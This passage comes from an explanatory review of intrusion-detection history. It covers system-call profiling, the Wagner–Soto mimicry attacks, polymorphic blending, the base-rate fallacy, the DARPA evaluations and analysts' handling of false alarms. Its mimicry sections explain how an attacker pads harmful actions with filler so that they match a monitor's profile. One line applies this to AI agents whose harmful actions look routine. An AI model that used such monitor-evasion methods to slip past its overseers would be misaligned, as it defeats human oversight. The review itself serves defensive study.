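RealSecure and NFR detected the request in the opening packet, but they also accepted data that the target had discarded, which left them open to insertion attacks. SessionWall-3, the strictest of the four, ignored all the discarded requests but also missed the one that the target accepted.

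Ptacek and Newsham warn against ranking the products by the number of tests they failed, because a single bug could make a product fail many of them. They had only limited access to NetRanger, through an organization that already used it. NFR was a beta version of a programmable monitoring engine that its makers hadn't intended as a finished intrusion detector. Vendors could fix many of the bugs, but resolving the ambiguous cases required giving the monitor more information about the network.

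Attackers could also disable a monitor. It only copies traffic, so if it crashes or falls behind, the traffic continues uninspected. A monitor is easier to overload than any one of the computers it protects because it has to process the traffic for all of them.

Some products responded to an alarm by blocking the sender's address, which gave attackers a reason to cause false alarms. Sender addresses are easy to forge in some types of attack, so an attacker could send a fake attack that appeared to come from the servers that translate domain names into addresses, and the product would cut its own network off from them.

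### A profile built from system calls

A monitor that runs on the protected computer doesn't have to reconstruct network traffic, because it can observe each program's actions through the operating system. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) took this approach in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*. They profiled programs that run with full privileges, whereas most earlier anomaly detectors had profiled users, whose habits vary. These programs can do more damage than ordinary ones, but their range of behavior is narrower and more stable.

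Their detector records a program's system calls in order but ignores their arguments, such as the name of the file to open. The complete sequence of calls in a long run has probably never occurred before, but the order of calls within a short stretch is remarkably consistent. The profile therefore records which calls occur shortly after which others.

Forrest and colleagues illustrate the method with a trace of eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. (The call mmap maps a file or other data into memory, and getrlimit asks about a resource limit.) A window of four calls moves along the trace one call at a time. At each step, the detector records which calls come one, two and three places after the first call in the window. The full trace gives this profile:

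| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | none |

Now suppose that a new trace has open in place of mmap as its fourth call: open, read, mmap, open, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. The detector compares each pair of calls with the table and finds four mismatches:

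- The first open has another open three places later.
- The read has an open two places later.
- The new open has another open directly after it.
- The new open has getrlimit two places later.

The mmap before the changed call causes no mismatch, because the profile already includes mmap followed by open. A trace of L calls, with pairs up to k places apart, requires k(L − (k + 1)/2) comparisons. With L = 8 and k = 3, there are 18 comparisons, so the score is 4/18, or 22 percent.

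### What the system-call profile detected

For a realistic test, Forrest and colleagues chose sendmail, a large program that delivers email and had several documented vulnerabilities. They wrote 112 messages to exercise as many of its normal functions as possible, including forwarding, bounced mail and messages of various lengths. The messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six calls the profile needed only about 1,500 entries. Hardly any new entries appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Forrest and colleagues estimated that the profile covered about one in two million of the possible patterns, although sendmail could probably never produce many of the others.

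Other programs differed clearly from this profile. With the same window, about 5 percent of comparisons were mismatches for a web server and about 32 percent for a file-transfer program. Attacks caused smaller deviations because most of sendmail's activity during an attack was still normal. The following results are for a window of 11 calls. Forrest and colleagues compared the attack on lpr, a printing program, with a separate profile of lpr.

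| Event | Mismatches | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that makes sendmail append text to a protected file | 215 | 5.2% |
| Attack that overflows sendmail's memory, four runs | 286 to 1,047 | 1.7% to 5.3% |
| Attack through an old "decode" mail address | 57 | 0.3% |
| Attack on lpr | 31 | 2.2% |
| Two failed attacks on sendmail | 89 and 453 | 0.6% and 2.7% |
| Forwarding loop caused by a configuration error | 138 | 2.3% |

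Every attack produced mismatches, a notable result for a detector with no information about attacks. But the forwarding loop, in which two accounts send the same message back and forth, scored higher than three of the successful attack runs, so a threshold low enough to detect all the attacks would also raise an alarm for the loop. An administrator might welcome that alarm, since a loop can slow a machine down, but couldn't tell from the score whether an attacker or a mistake had caused it.

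The experiment also doesn't give a false-positive rate. Forrest and colleagues had added every new pattern from the 112 normal messages to the profile, so those messages caused no mismatches. They proposed testing on a regularly used mail server next. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji later built profiles from both live use and artificial tests in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998).

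Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss attacks in which the privileged program behaves normally. In a race-condition attack, for example, the program makes its usual calls, but the intruder takes over a file just after the program creates it and before the program restricts access to it. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may also leave the privileged programs' behavior unchanged.

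### Attacks that fit the profile

The people who wrote these attacks had no reason to avoid a system-call monitor. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) examined what would happen once attackers had a reason to do so. They excluded signature-based detectors because they considered them trivial to evade by varying the attack slightly.

A mimicry attack reaches the attacker's goal through a sequence of calls that the profile accepts. Suppose an attack needs to call open and then close. In the toy profile above, close never comes directly after open, so the detector reports a mismatch. The attacker can avoid this by calling open, getrlimit, mmap and close in that order, which causes no mismatches. The two extra calls don't interfere with the attack, and the attacker can ignore their results.

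Wagner and Soto concluded that an attacker can use nearly any system call as filler without affecting the attack, for instance by supplying an invalid argument so that the call fails. No detector they knew of checked whether a call had succeeded, and almost none checked its arguments, so opening a shared program library looked the same as opening the password file.

Wagner and Soto define A as the set of call sequences that the detector accepts and M as the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. A mimicry attack exists exactly when at least one sequence belongs to both sets (A ∩ M ≠ ∅).

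A detector with a window of six calls accepts or rejects each call based only on that call and the previous five. A finite-state machine, a diagram of states and permitted transitions, can therefore represent A, with each state standing for the last five calls. Another can represent the attack with any amount of filler between its steps. A standard algorithm combines the two machines and searches for a sequence that both accept. In the experiments this took less than a second. A defender could run the same search to test a detector before an attacker does.

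### What a mimicry attacker needs

The attacker needs to know how the detector works and have an approximate copy of the profile. Wagner and Soto consider the detector's workings hard to keep secret once many organizations use it. To approximate the profile, they suggest collecting profiles from several machines that run the same software and keeping only the patterns common to all of them. The copy can be incomplete, because the attack only has to use patterns that the target's profile contains.

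Finally, the attacker has to take control of the program without causing an unusual system call. This is often possible because an attack that overflows a program's memory can change which instructions the program executes without making any call to the operating system, so most system-call detectors can respond only to what the attacker does next.

Forrest and colleagues had argued that each site would have its own profile, so an attack that succeeded at one site might fail at another. Wagner and Soto expected machines with the same software to have similar profiles. They didn't measure how similar, so their study didn't settle the disagreement.

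### The experiment on pH

Wagner and Soto tested pH, a successor to the detector of Forrest and colleagues. It raises an alarm and also slows the suspicious program down. If m of the last 128 windows contain a mismatch, pH delays the next call by 2ᵐ units of time, so ten such windows cause a delay of 1,024 units. They trained it for two days on hundreds of large downloads from a file server. It then detected a published attack, chosen more or less at random, that they ran on that server.

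They next searched for a version of the attack that pH would accept. The original attack used 15 system calls to open a command shell. The first search found no acceptable version, however much filler it allowed, because three of the calls, including the one that starts a new program, could not be reached under the profile. The profile therefore ruled out this method of opening a command shell.

Wagner and Soto then changed the attack's goal to adding an account with full privileges to the password file, which didn't require any of the three calls. The search found a sequence of about 135 calls, of which eight carried out the attack and the rest were filler. The sequence caused no mismatches, so lowering the alarm threshold wouldn't have caught it. The process took a few hours.

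They checked the sequence with a second, stricter detector but didn't build a working attack from it or run it against a machine that pH protected. They also tested only one attack, one server program, one operating system and one detector. Their work therefore shows that mimicry is a risk, but not how common or practical it would be. They add that Tan, Killourhy and Maxion had independently found, with different methods, that attackers could hide from such detectors.

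Wagner and Soto advised designers to record arguments and error codes and to keep profiles as small and precise as possible. Later detectors learned which argument values were normal, which makes mimicry harder because the filler must also have plausible arguments. More detail doesn't help if the harmful action is part of the program's normal work. The same problem occurs with AI agents whose harmful actions look routine.

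### Signatures for worms that change

Researchers who examined the content of network traffic also tried to improve signatures. They were mainly concerned with worms, programs that spread from computer to computer on their own. A fast worm could spread widely before analysts finished writing a signature by hand. A worm could also carry a mutation engine like those in polymorphic viruses.

In *Polygraph* (2005), Newsome, Karp and Song presented a system that automatically generates signatures for polymorphic worms. They observed that a worm can't change everything about itself, because the attack still has to work on the target program. Some parts often have to stay the same in every copy, such as the keywords that a network protocol requires or the memory address to which the attack redirects the program. Poorly disguised code can add other constant parts.

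Each of these parts may be too short or too common to identify a worm, so Polygraph combines several. If three parts occur independently in 50, 20 and 0.1 percent of harmless requests, only 0.01 percent of those requests contain all three.

Polygraph can produce several types of signature. One requires all the parts in any order, and another requires them in a fixed order. A third scores each part by how much more often it occurs in suspicious than in harmless traffic, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. It can still detect a copy that lacks one of the parts.

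Newsome and colleagues report few missed attacks and few false alarms on a range of polymorphic worms. But the system needs samples of a worm before it can write a signature, so it can't protect the first victims. Tests of such systems also relied on worms that corrupt a program's memory, which suit the method because they often need a particular memory address. Attacks on other types of flaw may have fewer constant parts. Large outbreaks of highly polymorphic worms hadn't yet occurred, so there was little evidence from real use.

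A signature can also describe the flaw that an attack exploits, which stays the same when the attack changes. Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006) developed this approach in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*. If a program reserves 100 bytes for a name and doesn't check the length, a rule can flag every name longer than 100 bytes, whatever the bytes are. Such a signature covers all polymorphic and metamorphic variants of an attack on that flaw. Brumley and colleagues derive the signature by analyzing the vulnerable program together with a sample attack, so someone has to discover the flaw first.

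### Attacks that blend into normal traffic

Polymorphism alone doesn't defeat a profile of normal traffic. Copies of a worm may all look different from each other and still look nothing like ordinary requests. PAYL, the detector that learns how often each byte value normally occurs, was meant to exploit this. For packets of a given length, its profile contains the mean frequency mᵢ and the standard deviation sᵢ of each of the 256 byte values. If fᵢ is the frequency of value i in a new packet, PAYL calculates the distance

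d = Σ |fᵢ − mᵢ| / (sᵢ + α)

and raises an alarm if d is too large. The small constant α prevents division by zero.

The formula uses only byte frequencies, so the order of the bytes does not affect the result. Suppose normal packets of 100 bytes contain, on average, 20 As, 20 Bs and 60 Cs, and an attack consists of 20 As and 20 Bs. If the attacker adds 60 Cs where the target ignores them, the frequencies match the profile and the distance is zero.

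Prahlad Fogla and colleagues developed this idea in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006), which treats the attack as a form of mimicry. The attacker observes normal traffic to the target and estimates the profile, then encodes the attack's code with byte values common in that traffic and adds padding to correct the remaining differences. Fogla and colleagues showed that such attacks are feasible, using PAYL as a case study. The technical report *Advanced Polymorphic Worms* (2005) had already described a worm that blends into normal traffic. Three anomaly detectors, including PAYL, failed to detect it reliably.

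A blending attacker needs much the same information as Wagner and Soto's attacker, who must know the detector's method and have an approximate profile. The packet must also have room for padding, and the routine that decodes the attack must remain executable, so the attacker can't freely choose the routine's bytes. A profile of byte pairs is harder to match than one of single bytes, because changing one byte alters two pairs.

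Yingbo Song and colleagues examined those decoding routines in *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (2007). Shellcode is machine code that an attacker injects into a program, and polymorphic shellcode starts with a routine that decodes the rest. A 30-byte routine is one of 2²⁴⁰ possible byte strings. Most of these strings wouldn't decode anything, but Song and colleagues found that the ones that do vary too much for any known type of signature or statistical model to cover. They also built a better polymorphic engine than the existing ones to show that attackers hadn't reached the limits of the technique.

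Their conclusion rests on experiments, so it is weaker than Cohen's proof that no perfect virus detector exists. It also covers only the decoding routine, so a signature could still match constant parts elsewhere in an attack, such as the protocol keywords that Polygraph uses.

Song and colleagues recommended modeling normal content instead of malicious content. One of them, Salvatore Stolfo, had helped design PAYL. Blending attacks had already shown that an attacker could imitate a simple profile of normal content, but a more detailed profile leaves the attacker less freedom. A detector can also choose at random which parts of each packet to model and keep the choice secret, so that an attacker who has observed normal traffic still doesn't know exactly what to imitate.

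## Rare attacks and the cost of false alarms (1998–2022)

A detector can be of little use even if no attacker has learned to evade it. Attacks make up such a tiny share of the events it inspects that even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) calculated how low the rate has to be for a detector to be useful.

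He starts with a medical test that gives the right result for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people. The disease affects 1 person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and the test identifies 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1 percent chance of being sick. Most people guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

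### Two intrusions in a million records

Axelsson applied the same reasoning to a hypothetical site with a few dozen Unix machines and about as many users. Its machines write 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting an average of ten records. He estimated that average from an earlier study of the traces intrusions leave in system logs. The base rate is therefore 20 records in a million.

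Let I mean that a record belongs to an intrusion and A that the detector raises an alarm. The detection rate is then P(A|I), the probability of A given I, and the false-positive rate is P(A|¬I), where ¬I means "not I". Real alarms make up a share P(I) × P(A|I) of all records, and false alarms make up P(¬I) × P(A|¬I), so the precision is:

P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(¬I) × P(A|¬I)]

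This is Bayes' theorem. For a detector that catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it gives

P(I|A) = 0.00002 × 1 / (0.00002 × 1 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.667

or about two-thirds, which Axelsson gives as 66 percent. The day's records can also be grouped into 100,000 events of ten records each, two of which are intrusions. The base rate stays the same, and the results are easier to picture as daily counts.

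| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Real alarms per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| 70% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 | 100 | 1.4% |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% |

Better detection barely helps. Dividing real alarms by false ones shows why:

real alarms / false alarms = [P(I) / P(¬I)] × [P(A|I) / P(A|¬I)]

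The defender cannot change the first fraction, which is about 1 to 50,000. Raising the detection rate from 70 to 100 percent multiplies the result by only 1.43, while lowering the false-positive rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 multiplies it by 100. At least half of the alarms will be real only if the false-positive rate is no higher than roughly the base rate times the detection rate.

The formula gives a chance close to 100 percent that nothing is wrong when the detector raises no alarm. This doesn't show that the detector works. The chance would also be close to 100 percent with the detector switched off, because 99.998 percent of the records are harmless.

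Axelsson then compared his target, 70 percent detection at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, with published test results. The anomaly detectors in one study had false-positive rates at least ten times the target. Across all the studies, several systems missed the target by a factor of 10 to 1,000, so between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would have been real. The best signature-based system came close to the target, as did two methods that learned from the system calls of privileged programs. He left open whether such results would hold outside the laboratory. In an earlier version of the paper, Axelsson (1999) warned that making a signature more general, to catch more variations of an attack, also increases the risk of false alarms.

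### Testing the assumptions

Axelsson had no measurements of how often intrusions occur, and he calls his probabilities subjective. With 20 intrusions a day instead of two, a detector that caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a higher precision, 17 percent, but would still raise five false alarms for each real one.

His choice of unit also matters. If the detector judges single records instead of events, with the same false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it raises about ten false alarms a day instead of one. It also raises up to 20 real alarms, so the precision is still two-thirds. But the real alarms come from only two intrusions, so an analyst who treats each intrusion as one case has 12 cases to investigate, of which two are real.

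Other researchers objected that a detector doesn't have to analyze everything. If it can safely discard 99 percent of the events because they use a protocol that no attack exploits, 1,000 events remain, and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 produces one false alarm a day. McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, partly accepts this objection but concludes that DARPA, the US military's research agency, needed to specify what its goal of 0.1 percent for false alarms was a percentage of. In the example, one false alarm a day is 0.1 percent of the events analyzed and 0.001 percent of all events, but the analyst's work is the same either way.

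Bayes' theorem gives the same average precision whether false alarms arrive singly or in bursts, because it doesn't require errors to be independent. But bursts can be much less work to review, because an analyst who finds that 100 alarms share a harmless cause can dismiss them together.

Axelsson's least certain assumption concerns the analyst. He imagined a single security officer with other duties, who could respond to only a few alarms and would stop trusting the detector if half of them were false. Nobody had tested this in intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in workplaces such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. Those studies suggested that most people would distrust a device long before half its alarms were false. If so, hiring more analysts would solve only part of the problem, because even a team large enough to investigate 102 alarms a day would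 learn from experience that an alarm almost never means an intrusion.

### The Lincoln Laboratory evaluations

False-positive rates from different research groups were hard to compare because the groups tested their systems on different data. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran evaluations for DARPA that tested several systems on the same data. Real traffic would have exposed private communications, so the laboratory generated the harmless background traffic and the attacks. The 1998 data imitated the traffic of a US Air Force base. Participants received seven weeks of this data for training, with a list of the attacks it contained, and then had to find attacks in new data.

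The results of the second evaluation looked good by Axelsson's standard. In *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, Lippmann, Haines and colleagues report that eight sites took part, the laboratory launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types, and the systems raised fewer than ten false alarms a day. The laboratory's limit for an operator was 100 alarms a day.

McHugh, of Carnegie Mellon University, considered the evaluations the only large-scale attempt at an objective comparison, but he gave the false-alarm results little weight. False alarms come from the background traffic, and the laboratory hadn't shown that its traffic would cause as many of them as real traffic does. Haines, Rossey and Lippmann call the traffic realistic in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*. According to McHugh, the published evidence for this covered features such as the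 word statistics of emails and how often users ran various Unix programs.

Real networks also carry a lot of odd but harmless traffic. Badly written software sends sudden floods of packets, splits data into tiny fragments or changes the data when it resends a packet. Much of this resembles the evasion techniques that Ptacek and Newsham described, so it is likely to cause false alarms. McHugh found no sign that the laboratory had included it.

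The artificial traffic was also very light. McHugh checked four days of the 1998 training data and found average rates between 8.8 and 51.4 kilobits per second, for a site that supposedly had hundreds of workstations. One building at Portland State University, with about 100 workstations, averaged about 500 kilobits per second. The laboratory reported false alarms per day, a figure that rises with traffic even if the detector stays the same. McHugh estimated that on a network carrying megabits per second, the systems might raise ten to a hundred times as many. If that also holds for the 1999 results, ten false alarms a day would become 100 to 1,000.

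The attacks were unrealistic in other ways. The 1998 data contained 99 denial-of-service attacks and only 64 probes, in which an attacker looks for weak points, even though probes were by far the most common attacks in practice. In the test phase, 45 attacks targeted one machine and 28 targeted another. A participant could have reduced false alarms without improving the detector by watching only the few machines that came under attack, although McHugh didn't accuse anyone of doing this.

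McHugh also objected to the scoring. The laboratory wanted to show how detection and false alarms changed with the threshold, so it asked participants to give each alarm a confidence score. This makes sense for a detector that calculates a score, but a signature either matches or it doesn't. At a meeting, someone suggested that a system could report 50 percent confidence after seeing half the steps of an attack. McHugh compared this to recognizing the string "acbd" as "abcd" with 50 percent confidence.

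His critique shows that the laboratory hadn't demonstrated that its traffic was realistic, but not that the traffic distorted the results. He relied on public documents and accepted that a fuller account might answer some of his objections. In both years, the systems were very poor at detecting new attacks, a finding that hardly depended on the background traffic.

After the 1999 evaluation, participants had to explain their systems' errors. Many of the missed attacks were easy to correct, because researchers had concentrated on their methods and hadn't written signatures for every attack. The false alarms were more worrying. Participants attributed them to the normal variability of traffic and to an overlap between normal and attack traffic. McHugh wondered whether this was a flaw in their methods or a problem that nobody could solve.

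### Why anomaly detection rarely left the laboratory

Ten years later, researchers had published many machine-learning systems for detecting network intrusions, but few organizations used machine learning for this purpose. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why the same techniques had succeeded in product recommendation, text recognition and spam filtering. They argued that finding attacks is fundamentally different from those tasks.

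Part of the difference is how much harm errors do. An online shop loses little by recommending the wrong book. Text-recognition software can correct many of its mistakes with a dictionary. A spam filter that lets an unwanted message through wastes a few seconds of the user's time, so its designer can accept more spam to protect legitimate mail. The designer of an intrusion detector has no similarly minor error to accept, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a single missed attack can do serious damage.

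Training data are also harder to obtain for anomaly detectors than for spam filters, which learn from large collections of both spam and legitimate mail. An anomaly detector often has examples only of normal traffic and has to treat everything else as suspect. Machine learning is worse at finding things unlike its examples than at recognizing things that resemble them. The approach also works only in a "closed world", where the examples cover every kind of normal activity, and no recording of a real network covers them all.

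A detector that correctly finds unusual events still leaves its user to work out what they mean. A computer that sends far more data than usual may be under an intruder's control, or it may be making its first backup. Even if Denning was right that attacks involve abnormal use, most abnormal use may not be an attack. Sommer and Paxson use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between reporting an anomaly and giving an operator a finding to act on. Local rules widen this gap because a company may forbid file sharing that a university tolerates, and traffic statistics alone don't show which rule applies.

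Normal traffic is hard to define because the volume of data, the length of connections and the mix of applications can all change sharply within seconds or hours, even on a network where nothing is wrong. A profile loose enough to accept these changes also makes it easier for an attacker to go undetected. Totals over longer periods vary less, but a short attack may not show up in them.

Researchers also lacked the data to measure these difficulties reliably. In 2010 the main public data sets were still the DARPA traffic and a collection derived from it, both about a decade old. Organizations seldom release real traffic because it contains private information, and removing that information can also remove details that a detector needs. Researchers who generate their own traffic face McHugh's objection.

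Sommer and Paxson argue from comparison and experience rather than a new experiment, and they don't claim that machine learning can't detect attacks. They advise researchers to choose a narrow task and decide beforehand which attacks matter and how much harm each type of error would do. Lecture slides from Stanford list further advice, such as classifying activity rather than searching for outliers, aggregating measurements over suitable intervals, and giving analysts additional information that helps them check alarms quickly. Classification requires examples of both harmless and malicious activity, so it suits variants of known attacks better than new types. Developers can also use machine learning to find which features distinguish an attack, then build a detector that uses those features without machine learning. Whatever the method, Sommer and Paxson want researchers to find out what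 a detector responds to and why, since a low error rate may reflect a quirk of the test data.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

Axelsson had to guess how security staff would respond to false alarms. To find out, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives* (2022). The interviewees worked in seven security operations centers, the teams that monitor organizations' computers for attacks.

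Fourteen of the 20 survey participants agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. Nine received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day. Some, in large companies with fewer than 20 analysts, received more than 100,000, or over 5,000 per analyst. Software combines related alerts into a smaller number of alarms, so nobody reads every alert. One participant estimated from memory that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat (a precision of 1 percent), and another estimated 50 in 200 (25 percent).

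The paper's title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99 percent of the alarms were false positives and that staff still had to look at them. When Alahmadi and colleagues asked analysts what they meant by "false positive", they found that the term covered two different things. A false alarm, in the analysts' sense, has no security-related event behind it. A "benign trigger" occurs when the detector finds what it was designed to find, but the organization has a legitimate reason for the activity. For example, one team used signatures that recognized vulnerable versions of Java. Many companies knowingly run old versions, so the signatures produced a large number of accurate alarms that nobody intended to act on.

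Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the supposed 99 percent were benign triggers and that the figure therefore doesn't measure how well the tools work. They base this on what analysts told them, not on a count of alarms. The distinction doesn't change Axelsson's calculation, because a benign trigger takes up time and isn't an intrusion, but it does affect the remedy. A developer can improve a signature that matches the wrong thing, but only someone who knows the organization can decide that a correct match is unimportant.

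Some cases have elements of both. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use in SQL injection. Each sale set off an alarm. The analyst who described this called the signature poor but said the team couldn't turn it off.

Analysts often needed information that no detector had. One team noticed an unusual amount of network traffic and later learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. Another was suspicious when a customer's network went quiet on a Friday, until it considered the customer's local working week. Commercial tools made the work harder because they often gave only a one-sentence description of an alarm and didn't show their detection logic. Only two of the 20 survey participants used tools based on machine learning, and one interviewee expected such tools to raise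 many false alarms because people don't do the same things every day.

Some teams that worked for outside customers also passed doubtful alarms on to them, because they feared fines or a loss of reputation if they failed to report an attack. The customers then had to deal with the extra alarms.

However, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues had found in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019) that analysts didn't regard false positives as a significant problem. The two meanings of "false positive" may explain part of the disagreement, since an analyst who is used to benign triggers may not blame the detector for them. Both studies relied on interviews, and Alahmadi and colleagues recruited participants through existing contacts, mostly in the security industry and in Europe.

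Ignoring an alarm can have severe consequences. In 2013, attackers installed malware on the network of the US retailer Target to steal customers' credit card data. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a recently installed detection tool recognized the malware, and Target's security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action. They suggest that staff may have distrusted the alarm, although the case doesn't prove that earlier false alarms were the cause. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had disabled that function. Many security teams do the same because an automatic response to a false alarm can interrupt legitimate business.

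People who decide whether an alarm is real can't always explain their decisions. For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), researchers showed 12 employees of one security operations center real alarms from their own workplace. They correctly judged whether an alarm indicated a real problem in 83 percent of cases, but could seldom justify their answer correctly.

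## Behavior monitoring on ordinary computers (2005–2026)

In the mid-2000s, antivirus companies began adding behavior monitors to products for home computers. False alarms were still a problem, but monitors might catch attacks that signatures missed. Criminals could turn old malware into new files faster than analysts could write signatures, and some attacks exploited flaws that no antivirus company had heard of.

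### Old malware in new files

By 2006, polymorphic viruses had become less common. Stepan (2006) explains in *Improving proactive detection of packed malware* that most malware authors used high-level programming languages, in which a polymorphic virus is very difficult to write. They used packers instead. A packer compresses a program and adds a routine that unpacks it when it runs, so the stored file looks different but the program does the same thing. Stepan, who worked at Microsoft, reports that more than half of the new samples the company received were existing malware in a different packer. Anyone with minimal computer skills could use most of these tools, and malware authors produced 10 to 15 modified packers a month.

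Scanners could run a packed program in an emulator until it unpacked itself, as they did with polymorphic viruses. But those viruses were small, and most needed at most a couple of million instructions to decrypt themselves. A large file, or one packed several times, could need billions. Stepan estimates that an emulator ran about 10 million instructions per second, so a file that needed 3 billion would delay the scan by five minutes.

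Most antivirus engines had a separate unpacking routine for each packer, and a small change to the packer could stop the scanner from recognizing it. Stepan proposed replacing emulation with a faster method that translates each block of a program once and reuses the result. Even this method didn't guarantee a signature match, because some packers also altered the program's code, so the unpacked copy differed from the original.

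In 2009, the chief executive of the antivirus company AVG said its analysts saw 40,000 unique samples a day. A behavior monitor could ignore much of this variety, since a new packer doesn't change what the malware does after it unpacks itself.

### Attacks that came before the signature

Antivirus companies knew even less about zero-day attacks, because data usually became available only after someone had discovered the attack. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) studied past attacks using records from Symantec, where they worked. The records covered about 300 million different executable files, harmless or malicious, that users had downloaded on 11 million computers.

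The researchers started with publicly known flaws and looked up the signatures that Symantec had written for malware exploiting them. They listed every file those signatures had detected and searched the download records for each file's earliest appearance. If a file had appeared before the flaw became public, they counted it as a zero-day attack. For example, the Stuxnet worm exploited a flaw in the way Windows handles shortcuts, which became public on July 17, 2010. A file exploiting the same flaw appeared in the records on February 13, 2008, almost two and a half years earlier.

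Bilge and Dumitras identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously connected with zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a median of 8 months and an average of 312 days. Fifteen of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied, which suggests that attackers mostly used them against selected targets.

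The count is probably far too low. The method could recognize a file only by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, so it could miss polymorphic attacks. It also had trouble with attacks hidden in documents, because the download records covered only executable files. By the paper's count, Symantec's analysts had listed 31 zero-day flaws for the same years, and the method missed 24 of them. Most of the exploits it missed were polymorphic. The durations may also be too short, since the records began only in February 2008.

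The study shows that attackers could use a flaw for months before anyone had a reason to write a signature for it. It doesn't test whether a behavior monitor would have stopped these attacks. A downloaded file shows that an attack reached a computer, but not that it succeeded.

### From events to a verdict

In 2005, Symantec bought WholeSecurity, a developer of behavioral detection, and used its technology in SONAR, an add-on for Norton AntiVirus 2007. SONAR evaluated hundreds of attributes of the software on a computer. Some counted in a program's favor, such as adding a shortcut to the desktop or an entry to Windows' list of installed programs. At first, SONAR ran only during a virus scan. Norton AntiBot, which Symantec released separately in 2007, monitored running programs continuously but couldn't detect malware on the disk that wasn't running.

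The 2012 version of SONAR tracked more than 500 attributes, and Symantec's analysts combined them into rules. The company gave the example of a process that accesses the system folder, tries to contact an outside server, has no visible window and downloaded more than 15 files the day before. Each of these traits may be harmless alone, but a rule can stop any process that has all four. Like the attack diagrams in STAT, such a rule is a signature of actions.

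Combining events reduces false alarms, though by less than you would expect from multiplying their individual rates. Suppose the four attributes apply to 10, 30, 20 and 1 percent of harmless processes. If they were independent, only 6 harmless processes in 100,000 would have all four. But a single job can involve all of them. An automatic updater, for example, might contact its maker, download many files and install them in the system folder without opening a window.

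CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a later system, the Falcon sensor, which the security company installs on its customers' computers. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe when a process starts or a program writes, changes or deletes a file. It loads before ordinary programs so that it can also observe malware that launches during startup.

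The sensor filters these events, keeps a history of them in a local database, and checks that history together with current activity for "indicators of attack". Some of the detection logic, made up of machine-learning models and other code, comes with each version of the sensor. CrowdStrike's engineers also write behavioral rules, which the company sends out as data files between versions. The sensor compares details of the observed activity with regular expressions in these rules (text patterns that can include wildcards), so it still uses the older technique of text matching.

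A monitor can also use information from other computers. Symantec gives a reputation score to files it can't yet classify as harmless or malicious, and it added reputation data to SONAR in the 2010 products. Such scores can depend on how many people have a file. An attacker who sends every victim a different copy avoids file signatures, but each copy is then rare, which can lower its score. Bilge and Dumitras suggest that such scores could make zero-day exploits less effective. However, new legitimate programs are also rare at first, so they can receive low scores too.

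Security companies also run suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does. Bilge and Dumitras used Symantec's records of such runs to find the programs that malicious documents installed after a successful attack. Malware can run in a sandbox without harming the user's computer, but it may behave differently there, as it could in the older emulators.

### What has already happened

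A behavior monitor can't classify a program by its behavior until the program has acted. In Symantec's example, the process had downloaded files a day earlier, and the rule wouldn't match until the other three conditions were met. A monitor in the kernel can stop the action that completes the pattern, but the earlier actions have already taken place.

Some products therefore try to reverse a program's changes after they identify it as malware. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026), from a laboratory that tests security products, counts an attack as stopped if the product prevents or reverses all the changes within a set time. This is a reasonable test for changes to files and settings, but reversing them doesn't undo data theft. A product can restore a file if it kept a copy, but it can't retrieve a password that the malware has already sent to someone else.

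A monitor can also show an alert and let a person decide. AV-Comparatives gives a product half credit if the computer stays safe only when the user makes the right choice. Asking first avoids automatically stopping a legitimate program, but few home users can judge an unfamiliar process, and company analysts have many other alerts to review. Blocking a program at its first suspicious event would prevent more damage, but the decision would be based on the least evidence.

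### Classifiers tested on the past

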